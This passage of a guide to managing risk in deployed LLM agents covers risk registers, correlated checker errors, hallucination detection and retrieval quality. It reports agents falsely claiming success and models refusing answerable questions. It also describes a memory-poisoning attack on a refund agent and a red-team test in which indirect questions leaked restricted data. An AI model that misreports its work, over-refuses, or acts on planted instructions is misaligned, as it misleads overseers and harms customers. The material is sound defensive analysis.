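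Software can make the scoring faster, though not necessarily more accurate. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model proposes the capabilities and scores and people edit them. Participants in a small pilot at GovTech rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 and agreed that it more than halved the time needed. The accuracy rating shows only how the output looked to participants, because Foo and colleagues did not compare the scores with how often the failures occurred. One participant found that the tool had missed a capability, which can matter more than a wrong score because every risk attached to that capability is left out too.

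A company can measure how often common failures happen instead of relying on judgement. The retailer could check 500 refunds by hand and estimate its error rate fairly well. For a leak that happens once in five years, it mostly has to guess, and it would do better to record a range than a single number.

### IMDA's risk factors and threat modelling

IMDA's framework has no register or scores, and it leaves organisations to weigh its risk factors themselves. The table below applies the factors to the refund agent.

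| Factor | Affects | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Low, because mistakes cost customers money |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads names, addresses and purchase histories |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can send money and messages |
| Reversibility | Impact | Staff can correct a record but cannot unsend an email |
| Access to outside systems | Both | Reads text written by strangers |
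| Autonomy | Likelihood | Lower if it follows a fixed procedure |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Has to interpret a policy over several steps |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Higher if the retailer bought the agent ready-made |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low for one agent, higher if several interact |

A manager can go through this table in an hour, before development starts, and may conclude that a fixed workflow would be safer than an agent. Companies can also turn the factors into a simple procedure. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA describes, rated each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review was, and used the ratings to decide how much its agent could do alone. However, the factors do not lead to particular controls, so two managers could agree on every row of the table and still choose different safeguards.

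ARC gives assessors the same starting list, and an auditor can check each decision. However, GovTech Singapore expects an organisation to need six to twelve months to adapt the register, pilot it on two or three systems and roll it out. Even then, the method covers only risks that are already in the register or that somebody thinks to add.

Threat modelling can find others, because it starts from the paths an attacker could take through one system. Suppose a customer's email claims that the retailer has agreed to refund them without a return. The refund agent saves the claim as a note in its memory. Three weeks later the customer asks for $90 back, and the agent reads its note and pays. ARC's register has separate entries for poisoned memory and for unauthorised transactions, and a team scoring them one at a time might consider both unlikely. A taint trace would reveal the combination by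 following the customer's words through the memory to the payment tool. The retailer could then break the path by having the payment software check the returns record and ignore the agent's notes.

Threat modelling takes skilled work, which the team has to repeat when the system changes, and IMDA advises updating the threat model regularly. The method also does little about mistakes that involve no attacker. A team could sensibly use IMDA's factors first to decide whether to build the agent, then ARC's register to find the ordinary controls, and finally threat modelling for agents that both read text from strangers and can take damaging actions.

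### Residual risk when controls are layered

The last step in ARC is to judge the residual risk, and ARC provides no formula or template for this. The register may include risks with no known effective control, so teams have to decide whether to accept them. For the fact-checking agent, GovTech Singapore names three residual risks: sophisticated prompt injection, false information that spreads from step to step, and poor judgement of sources. The planned responses are monitoring, user feedback and small pilots with subject experts.

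A company that knows how often its checks fail can estimate how many errors will get past them. Suppose the retailer adds two checks on refunds, and each misses 20% of the wrong ones. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong refunds get past both checks, or four of the 100 a month. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get through, or ten a month. If the two checks miss exactly the same refunds, 20 a month get through, as many as with one check.

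Measurements on agents suggest that the 10% case is realistic when both checks are language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two models that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent. Together they missed 5.2%, so each model failed to catch about half of what the other let through. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own but 1.3% when combined with one of these models, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

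Models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagree about these items too, so some of the errors are debatable. If the errors of the retailer's two checks had a correlation of 0.39, about 10% of wrong refunds would go uncaught.

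Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

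Models probably share blind spots partly because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading both of the retailer's checks could therefore make their remaining errors more alike. Some cases are also hard for any model, and Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess overlap to this difficulty, depending on the measure. Shared errors may also make a model too lenient as a checker. Across 18 models, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) links stronger dependence between models to a greater tendency to endorse wrong answers.

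Combining a model with fixed rules is therefore likely to work better than adding another model, but Yang's test cases came from the project that built the rules, and no attacker was trying to evade them. On cloud-computing cases that they did not target, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. On another team's dataset, every check missed most cases, and the rules and models missed the same cases much more often.

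Improving one check may not make the combination catch more errors either. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three models had missed. The retailer should run both checks on the same sample of known wrong refunds and count how many both miss.

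## Hallucination monitoring

Hallucination monitoring means checking an agent's output for unsupported claims while people are using it. Software can check a reply before sending it and possibly stop a bad one, or check the logs afterwards, which is cheaper but helps only later customers. Most checks compare the reply with the retrieved text, so they measure faithfulness to those sources rather than truth. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that a statement can be true but missing from the source, or match a source that is wrong, as with the refund agent's outdated 60-day rule.

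Answers can score much higher for keeping to the retrieved text than for being correct. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a policy assistant for students, human raters gave the answers an average of 1.63 out of 2 for keeping to the text and 1.24 for correctness. An answer can also be faithful to the text but useless, and *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about company documents, gives the example of a reply that reports missing evidence when the question was answerable.

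Companies can be liable for what their software tells customers. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a death in the family, that customers could claim the bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, so checking the reply against that page would probably have exposed the mistake.

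### Testing each claim against the sources

The most detailed method splits an answer into separate claims and tests each one against the retrieved text. The score is:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose the refund agent writes that a kettle qualifies for a refund, that the customer has 30 days to return it, that the retailer will pay the postage and that the money will arrive within two days. If the policy and the order record support the first three claims and contain nothing about the fourth, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

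A language model usually does the splitting. Either another language model or an entailment model can then run the tests. An entailment model is a smaller program trained to classify whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. This reply would need one call to split it and four tests, which adds cost and delay, but the results show which sentence to fix. *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, recommends this kind of check for the accounting firm's own systems, along with blocking claims that have no source.

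The score depends on how the software counts claims. It could treat "return it within 30 days for a full refund" as one claim or two, and Belikova and Rykov warn that scores based on different splitting rules are not interchangeable. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so a reply with nine harmless true statements and one invented promise of $500 scores 0.9. For customer replies, acting on any unsupported claim about money is safer than setting a minimum score.

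Invented details are harder to catch than contradictions. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested how well seven models could tell whether a court decision supported a claim about it. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of those that the decision did not contain. A similar checker at the retailer would usually catch "60 days" where the policy has 30, but would more often miss an invented offer of free courier collection.

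Some systems use a test that takes less computation, comparing the embeddings of the answer and the sources. Like a similarity search, this test can barely distinguish a 30-day return window from a 60-day one. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) also warns that a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations in one dataset might catch only 60% in another.

### A second model as judge

A company can instead give a second model the question, the sources and the answer, and ask it whether the sources support the answer. This needs only a written instruction and one extra call per reply, although the call can be expensive if the sources are long. The second model also misses errors that come from outdated sources, and it can hallucinate too. It may also make the same errors as the first model, as the correlation studies described earlier suggest.

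Recent LLM judges can be quite accurate on single claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared judges with two human annotators, who each labelled about 100 claims from AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the two annotators on 90.2% and 95.0% of claims, and GPT-5.2 on 82.4% and 94.1%. Of the 46 claims that the second annotator considered unsupported, Gemini missed none and GPT-5.2 missed one.

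Whole answers can be harder to judge. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 gave an average groundedness score of 1.67, close to the human raters' 1.63. But its agreement with the raters on individual answers was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For correctness, agreement was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 gave clearly higher scores than the raters did. A judge like this could be useful for tracking an average from month to month, but it is poorly suited to deciding which customer gets a reply.

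Labelled examples may help a judge detect hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a judge that receives human-labelled hallucinations from other models' answers about the same article. The retailer could do something similar, since many of its emails concern the same few pages of policy.

### Comparing repeated answers

Consistency methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. A widely used one, SelfCheckGPT, tests whether the extra answers support the original. Another, semantic entropy, first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the formula as:

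SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. A simple version uses the share of answers in each group instead. If four of five answers give a 30-day return window and one gives 60, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. It would be 1.61 if all five answers differed and 0 if they were all the same.

These methods need no source text, so they also work on questions that the documents do not cover. But generating five extra answers per email would add 50,000 model calls a month for the retailer. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that these methods also miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If the model uses the same outdated policy on every attempt, all five answers may give 60 days, and the entropy will be 0.

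Detectors that generate extra answers to compare don't necessarily catch hallucinations better. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four small open models. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random correct one, so 50% is guessing. On answers based on retrieved text, semantic entropy scored 51% to 61% and one version of SelfCheckGPT scored 61% to 71%. A measure based on how improbable the model's own words were scored 62% to 74%. It costs much less to run because it needs no extra answers, but it needs word probabilities, which not every provider of rented models supplies.

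Combining signals may detect hallucinations better than using a single signal. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 60% for semantic entropy alone and 82% for its best combination of 31 signals.

### Checking tool calls

Ordinary software can check an agent's tool calls against a schema, a formal description of the inputs each tool accepts. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the input names match and no required input is missing, and that each value has the right type. *Gecko* (2026) adds limits on values, such as a maximum or a list of permitted options. IMDA recommends strict input formats for tools.

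Checking tool calls against a schema is deterministic and takes almost no compute. The check would reject a call to a refund tool that does not exist, or one with "fifty" where the amount should be a number. But it would accept a $50 refund on the wrong order, because any valid order number satisfies the schema. *Gecko* has an optional model-based check for errors of meaning, which has the usual weaknesses of a model used as a judge.

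The agent can also misreport what a tool returned. *ToolHACE* (2026) distinguishes answers that contradict the tool's output, add unsupported material or leave something out. False success, in which the agent reports finishing a task it did not finish, is particularly harmful. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment failed.

Judges are poor at finding false successes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the strongest judge found 13% of them when it could flag one run in ten. A simple classifier trained on past runs found 72%, and half of its flags were correct. The retailer can avoid the problem for refunds by having software send the confirmation only after the payment system reports success.

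### How accurate the detectors are

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on the same datasets. HaluEval contains false answers that a model wrote on request, while RAGTruth and the new TRIVIA+ contain errors that models made while trying to answer properly. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags.

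| Detector | HaluEval precision / recall | RAGTruth precision / recall | TRIVIA+ precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 78% / 87% | 48% / 86% | 60% / 82% |
| SelfCheckGPT with the same model | 88% / 86% | 21% / 92% | 63% / 73% |
| Small model trained on labelled answers | 99.9% / 99% | 64% / 70% | 58% / 77% |

The trained detector was nearly perfect on the deliberate errors and much worse on the natural ones. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy therefore means little unless the buyer knows where the test errors came from. All the detectors also did worse on long sources. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on sources over 5,000 characters (about two pages). The trained detector's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

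Newer judges would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 3.5, which dates from 2024. Some apparent false alarms may also be real errors that the labels missed. Of the 25 apparent false alarms that *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed, 22 pointed to a different error in the answer, two came from faulty labels and one was unclear.

A published ranking is a poor way to choose a hallucination detector. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that detectors ranked differently across families of small models, and recommended retesting them on the model a company will use.

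### How often deployed systems hallucinate

Hallucination rates vary so much with the task that no single figure describes current models. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a deployed financial assistant in which human assessors flagged errors in 960 of 2,265 answers. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224. If the same share holds for the other flagged answers, about 21.9% of all the answers contained a hallucination.

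Rates can be higher for agents that work in several steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested agents based on six model configurations on 42 industrial tasks and found hallucinations in 52.4% to 81.0% of runs. A low rate per step can produce a high rate per run. If an agent hallucinated independently at 10% of its steps, 57% of its eight-step runs would contain at least one hallucination.

Leaderboards such as Vectara's compare how often models add unsupported material when summarising the same articles. They can help a company choose a model, but they do not test it with the company's own documents or search system. The retailer would learn more by checking 500 of its own answers by hand. If ten were unsupported, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%.

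### What a flag is worth

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly answers are unsupported, and a detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the supported answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, about one in four, because good answers outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. If the agent hallucinated in 21.9% of its answers, as the Korean financial assistant did, about 82% of the same detector's flags would be right, but the detector would miss 438 bad answers a month.

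Real checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested software that looks for false references in scientific papers. This task differs from checking policy answers, but the paper also covers a base rate of 2%. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Checker | False references caught | False alarms | Flags that are right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
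| Rule-based tool | 82% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 22.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 3% |

The rule-based tool has an advantage because the same team developed it alongside the benchmark. The table also shows why the judge in Chen and colleagues' test would work poorly for the retailer. Its 60% precision came from a dataset in which 35% of the answers were bad, and the results imply a false-alarm rate of about 29%. If 2% of answers were bad, only about 5% of its flags would be right.

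Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching a few more errors. If the retailer's detector caught 95% of bad answers instead of 80%, 28% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% but its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the share of correct flags would be 62%. Letting a model reason before it gives a verdict may not help reduce false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improved overall accuracy but reduced the share of errors caught when the limit on false alarms was strict.

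Flags can be more informative in aggregate than individually. The retailer can estimate its true error rate as (share of answers flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate), which is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. If flags rose to 8% of answers, the estimate would double to 4%.

But the detector itself can change. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate in *HALLMARK* rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September, and rewording the instructions changed some models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. At the retailer, a rise in false alarms from 5% to 6.5% would look almost the same as a doubling of hallucinations. Running the detector weekly on a fixed set of answers with known verdicts would distinguish the two.

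### Blocking, rewriting or sending to a person

If the retailer blocks every flagged reply, 490 customers a month lose a good answer and 40 still receive a bad one. Blocking makes sense when a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay, for example when the reply promises money.

Automatic rewriting avoids the delay but may damage good answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sent only flagged answers for repair, so the 203 hallucinated answers its detector missed stayed unchanged. Human annotators found no hallucination in about 19% of the answers sent for repair. At the retailer, that share would be 75%. Repairs are also hard to verify, because the automatic judges in the study often disagreed about which hallucinations remained.

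Sending all 650 flagged replies to staff would mean about 22 reviews a day. At three minutes each and $30 an hour, the reviews would cost $975 a month, or about $6 for each bad answer caught if the reviewers always decide correctly. Reading all 10,000 replies would take 500 hours, and Shoeibi and colleagues warn that human checking does not scale across a large organisation. The detector is therefore still useful for choosing what people read, even though most of its flags are wrong.

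The Singaporean company Cyber Sierra combines automatic review with a limit on retries. According to IMDA, Cyber Sierra's agent fills in security and compliance questionnaires, which often have hundreds of questions, by searching past questionnaires, policies and evidence files. At a large financial institution in Hong Kong, the agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

Each draft goes through two checks. In the first, a model judges whether the draft answers the question, fits the retrieved evidence and avoids unsupported claims. The second uses similarity scores and measures of faithfulness and relevance. The agent revises the draft in response, and the run stops if the draft has not passed both checks within three rounds. Cyber Sierra dealt with expired documents separately, by changing how it organised its sources.

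The limit on rounds matters because every retry gives a bad draft another chance to pass. Suppose the documents do not contain the answer, the agent invents one each time, and the review misses 20% of bad drafts. If the misses are independent, the chance that a bad draft passes is 49% within three rounds (1 − 0.8³) and 89% within ten. Feedback may improve some drafts, but when the answer is missing, it would be safer to stop after the first failure and ask a person. IMDA does not report how many wrong answers passed Cyber Sierra's checks.

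### Errors that pass from step to step

A check on each step can miss an error that began earlier, because each later step can be consistent with the one before it. Suppose the refund agent misreads an order date of 3 May as 3 June. It then correctly calculates from the wrong date that the order is within the 30-day window, approves the refund and writes a confirmation.

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) proposes comparing each step with the evidence the agent originally retrieved, and checking for shifts in meaning and unexplained rises in confidence. The system caught 89.4% of errors within one step of their appearing, with a 5.3% false-alarm rate and a delay of about 0.2 seconds per step. However, Mishra planted these errors, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that natural ones would be harder to find. The comparison would also fail if the original evidence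 was out of date.

AgentHallu (2026) defines the cause of a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. In the example above, that step is misreading the date, although the refund may be the first visible sign of trouble.

*DeFA* (2026) automatically identified this exact step in 52.7% of cases on one benchmark of failed runs, using almost nine model calls per run. The best earlier method identified it in 43.5%. DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% for runs of 33 to 130 steps. A person could read the refund agent's five-step log in a minute or two, but if an agent took a hundred steps, the retailer would often have to search most of the log by hand.

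## Retrieval quality and data freshness

Checking a reply against the retrieved text does not show whether the search found the wrong passage or an outdated one, so the retailer also has to control which passages the search finds and how current they are.

### From the document store to the prompt

Retrieval has four steps. Software indexes the documents, searches the index for passages that may answer the question, ranks them, and inserts the best few into the model's input. The right passage can get lost at any step.

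The index stores each passage with its embedding and metadata, such as source and date. Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. For example, one passage may allow returns within 30 days, while the next, which the search may miss, excludes opened headphones. Large indexes are also harder to search, because more passages resemble the right one. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested search on about 500,000 documents generated for a fictional technology company. As the index grew from 5,000 documents to the full set, both of the search methods tracked found a smaller share of the documents needed.

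A search can compare embeddings or match keywords. Keyword matching favours passages that share distinctive words with the question. Some agents instead explore the files directly, with the commands a programmer would use. Sun and colleagues compared these three methods on 500 questions, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers.

| Method | Needed documents found | Correct answers | Irrelevant documents per question |
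|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 68.4% | 68.8% | 9.0 |
| Embedding search | 46.0% | 51.4% | 9.3 |
| Agent exploring files | 55.8% | 60.6% | 2.0 |

Keyword search did better than embedding search even on questions that shared few words with the right document, finding 43.2% of the needed documents compared with 24.8%. Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models have had little exposure to project code names and other company jargon. The exploring agent returned much less irrelevant material but could take up to ten minutes per question. The test documents are synthetic, so a company should repeat the comparison on its own documents before choosing a method.

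Retrieval also depends on how the question is worded. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) studied failures in a large cyber-physical system (machinery controlled by software). The right procedure was among the first four results 41% of the time when the question was accurate and 19% when it was not. Customers rarely use a retailer's own terms, so tests with carefully worded questions will probably overstate how well its search works.

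Ranking determines which results the model receives. If a system ranks by similarity alone, five near-identical copies of the returns policy can take the first five places and push out the page on exceptions. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the results by their relevance to the question.

Giving the model more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also adds distracting text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that in some settings, answers got worse even though the right passage reached the model more often. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved, accuracy fell sharply for most systems on two of three datasets.

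### Precision and recall

Two measures describe the first k results of a search:

precision at k = relevant passages in the first k results ÷ k

recall at k = relevant passages in the first k results ÷ all relevant passages in the store

Suppose a customer wants to return headphones that arrived damaged, and four passages in the document store are relevant: the return window, the rule on damage, the rule on postage and the exclusion of opened headphones. The search returns five passages, including three of the relevant ones. Precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall at 5 is 3/4, or 0.75. If the search instead returns ten passages, including all four relevant ones, recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.4.

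Low precision is sometimes unavoidable. If only one document answers a question, precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.1, which partly explains the nine irrelevant documents per question in the table above. Recall is usually more important for a policy question, since a model can ignore a useless passage but cannot use one it never received. To measure recall, someone has to list the relevant passages for each test question, which the retailer could do for 100 real emails.

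Agents can fail at a task even when they retrieve many of the documents they need. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests conversational agents that consult a knowledge base, Gemini 3 Flash with keyword search found about half of the needed documents and completed 18.6% of tasks on a single attempt. It succeeded on all four attempts at only 6.2% of tasks. Keyword search also cost more, at $0.37 per task compared with $0.08 when the right documents were already in the input.

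### Whether the text is enough to answer

A search with a recall of 0.75 misses a quarter of the relevant passages. If the passage on opened headphones is among them, the agent may approve a return that the policy forbids. The retrieved text is sufficient if a careful reader could answer the question from it alone. The search doesn't flag insufficient text, because it always returns the closest passages it has, even if they are a poor match.

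Retrieved text that is relevant but insufficient to answer a question can lead to more wrong answers than no text at all. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites an earlier result by Joren and colleagues in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with insufficient text. In the paper's own tests, 12 small and medium-sized open models were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined. The most cautious model, Phi-4, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered.

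Chen, Hua and Xiao propose checking whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model writes anything. Their scorer tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient as a whole. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model that was asked directly. It takes about 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to run on every email, but it still gets about one pair in six wrong, and the retailer would have to choose a cut-off score using its own questions.

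Agents often search several times, which may make them less likely to say that the answer is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about features added to the game Minecraft after the date of the documents the models could search.

| Retrieval | Admits that the answer is missing | Accuracy when the answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
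| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The extra searches added almost no accuracy and made models less likely to decline. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. A refund agent could make the same mistake by applying the rules for bought items to rented ones. Larger and newer models were no better at declining. Some denied that the new feature existed, which Thakur and colleagues count as a failure because the models had no evidence for the denial.

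Here, the first search helped models decline to answer, whereas in Joren and colleagues' result, insufficient text made them answer wrongly. The two studies used different questions and instructions, so neither result predicts how a particular company's agent will behave.

Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can also make it decline answerable ones. One small model trained this way declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% without the training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. At that rate, most of the retailer's customers with ordinary questions would have to wait for a person.

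The strongest models do well when the answer is simply absent. GPT-5.4 declined all 20 such questions in Sun and colleagues' test with every search method. A recent Gemini model also declined all 20 in *Orbit AI*, where the much smaller Llama 3.2 scored 70% as a full agent. The strongest models still fail on harder cases. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark for enterprise agents, included agents built on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of these declined either of the two hardest questions.

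Customers also ask several things at once. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests score one answer per question, although an agent may need to answer one part and decline another. Suppose a customer emails to ask whether a kettle qualifies for a refund and when the money will arrive. If the documents cover only the first question, the agent should answer it and pass the second to staff.

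### False and conflicting text

Models answer much more accurately when their reference documents contain clutter than when they contain a plausible falsehood. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions with correct or altered reference documents. The table shows accuracy for three of the models, averaged over the degrees of alteration where several were tested.

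| Retrieved text | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Padded with uninformative text | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Correct and altered documents mixed | 95.0% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Plausible but false | 74.7% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

Yang and colleagues describe the documents in the third row as filler, but Llama could hardly have risen from 42.3% to 94.0% unless most of them still contained the answer. The row therefore shows that models can find an answer among filler, but not that they can answer correctly when the documents don't contain it.

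With correct documents, the three models perform almost equally well. With false documents, Opus does far better than Qwen, although Qwen does better with no documents. A company that tests its agent only on a clean document store would therefore miss this difference, which matters most when the store contains errors. Mixed evidence is less harmful than uniformly false evidence, but *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that accuracy starts to fall when even a small part of the text is misleading.

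Telling a model to decline when unsure helps when evidence is missing, but much less when evidence is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) explicitly told three small models to decline if the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing. When one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. This is consistent with the instruction, since the misleading passage does appear to answer the question.

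Setiawan also compared each answer with the model's answer without documents, and rejected it if the two conflicted. The rate of answering fell to 13.3%, but the check also rejected many correct answers. This check would help the retailer little, because a model has no independent knowledge of its returns policy.

Evidence on how well models handle conflicts between company documents is mixed. In a test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with keyword search correctly answered 18 of 20 questions on contradictory documents. But in *Era by Eon*, models answered one question about conflicting amounts correctly in only 7 of 36 runs, and six of those seven were by Claude Fable 5.1. Both samples are small. An agent can also carry a wrong amount into its later steps, which Mishra calls a retrieval cascade.

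### Access rights

The passage that best answers a question may be one the user isn't allowed to see. Software should apply the user's access rights before the search, so that a forbidden passage never reaches the model. Once the passage is in the input, only the model's behaviour or a filter on its output can keep the data from the user. For example, the model might refuse to quote a salary but confirm a guess about it.

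Filtering out forbidden passages before the search also gives better answers. If the software takes the ten best matches and then removes eight that are forbidden, the model gets only two passages. Filtering first gives it the ten best that the user may read. The software must use the rights of the person asking, not those of the agent, which may have access to everything. Those rights must also be current. If the software copies them into the index overnight, someone who changed departments this morning can still search their old department's files.

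A test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes supports keeping this decision away from the model. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that none of three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents that succeeded at the task often opened data they did not need or sent information to the wrong people, even without an attacker.

Some data need not reach the model. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, that never receives salaries or bank details. Separate protected hardware does the calculations, and the agent gets only reference numbers and the reasons for any flags. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that access rules on retrieval do not protect the agent's instructions, so those should not contain secrets either.

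### The Knovel test

City Developments, a Singaporean property group, built an agent that answers managers' questions about its business. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested the agent before launch. Their case study, *CityInsights*, is part of AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026).

A supervisor agent checks the user's role, identifies which domain the question concerns and passes the question to that domain's agent. If the user lacks access, the supervisor should block the request before any retrieval. Knovel tested this with seven accounts with different rights and four data domains (property, finance, commercial and hospitality), giving 28 combinations. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, held ordinary conversations and gradually introduced indirect questions about forbidden data. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's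 fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the replies with those that authorised accounts received.

The agent blocked most direct attempts and refused an indirect question at the start of a new conversation. But it answered the same question when testers asked it after several legitimate requests. Neither a long conversation nor indirect wording was enough alone. In some cases the agent confirmed or corrected a tester's partly right statement, which gives away the data just as an answer would.

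City Developments' design already called for access checks before retrieval. The checks were probably weak because they relied on an LLM agent to identify the question's domain from the conversation. A stronger design would have the database check the user's account for every record, whichever agent requests it, so that a question sent to the wrong domain returns nothing.

Knovel also found that retrieval was unstable. The system sometimes returned "unknown" for a reworded question even though a value existed. It also gave one property's average remaining lease as both 0.02 and 0.0177 years, which the case study reports as a discrepancy, although 0.0177 rounds to 0.02.

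City Developments fixed the access problem and the inconsistent numbers, and a second round of tests confirmed both fixes. As a side effect, the agent began refusing to explain how it reached its answers. The work covered about 1,000 interactions and took roughly 240 hours of Knovel's time and 50 of City Developments'. The case study doesn't include the number of attempts that got through, so it shows that the leak was possible but not how common it was.

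### How information goes out of date

A correct, permitted passage can still be old. Five different problems can cause this, and they need different remedies.

| Problem | What has happened | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
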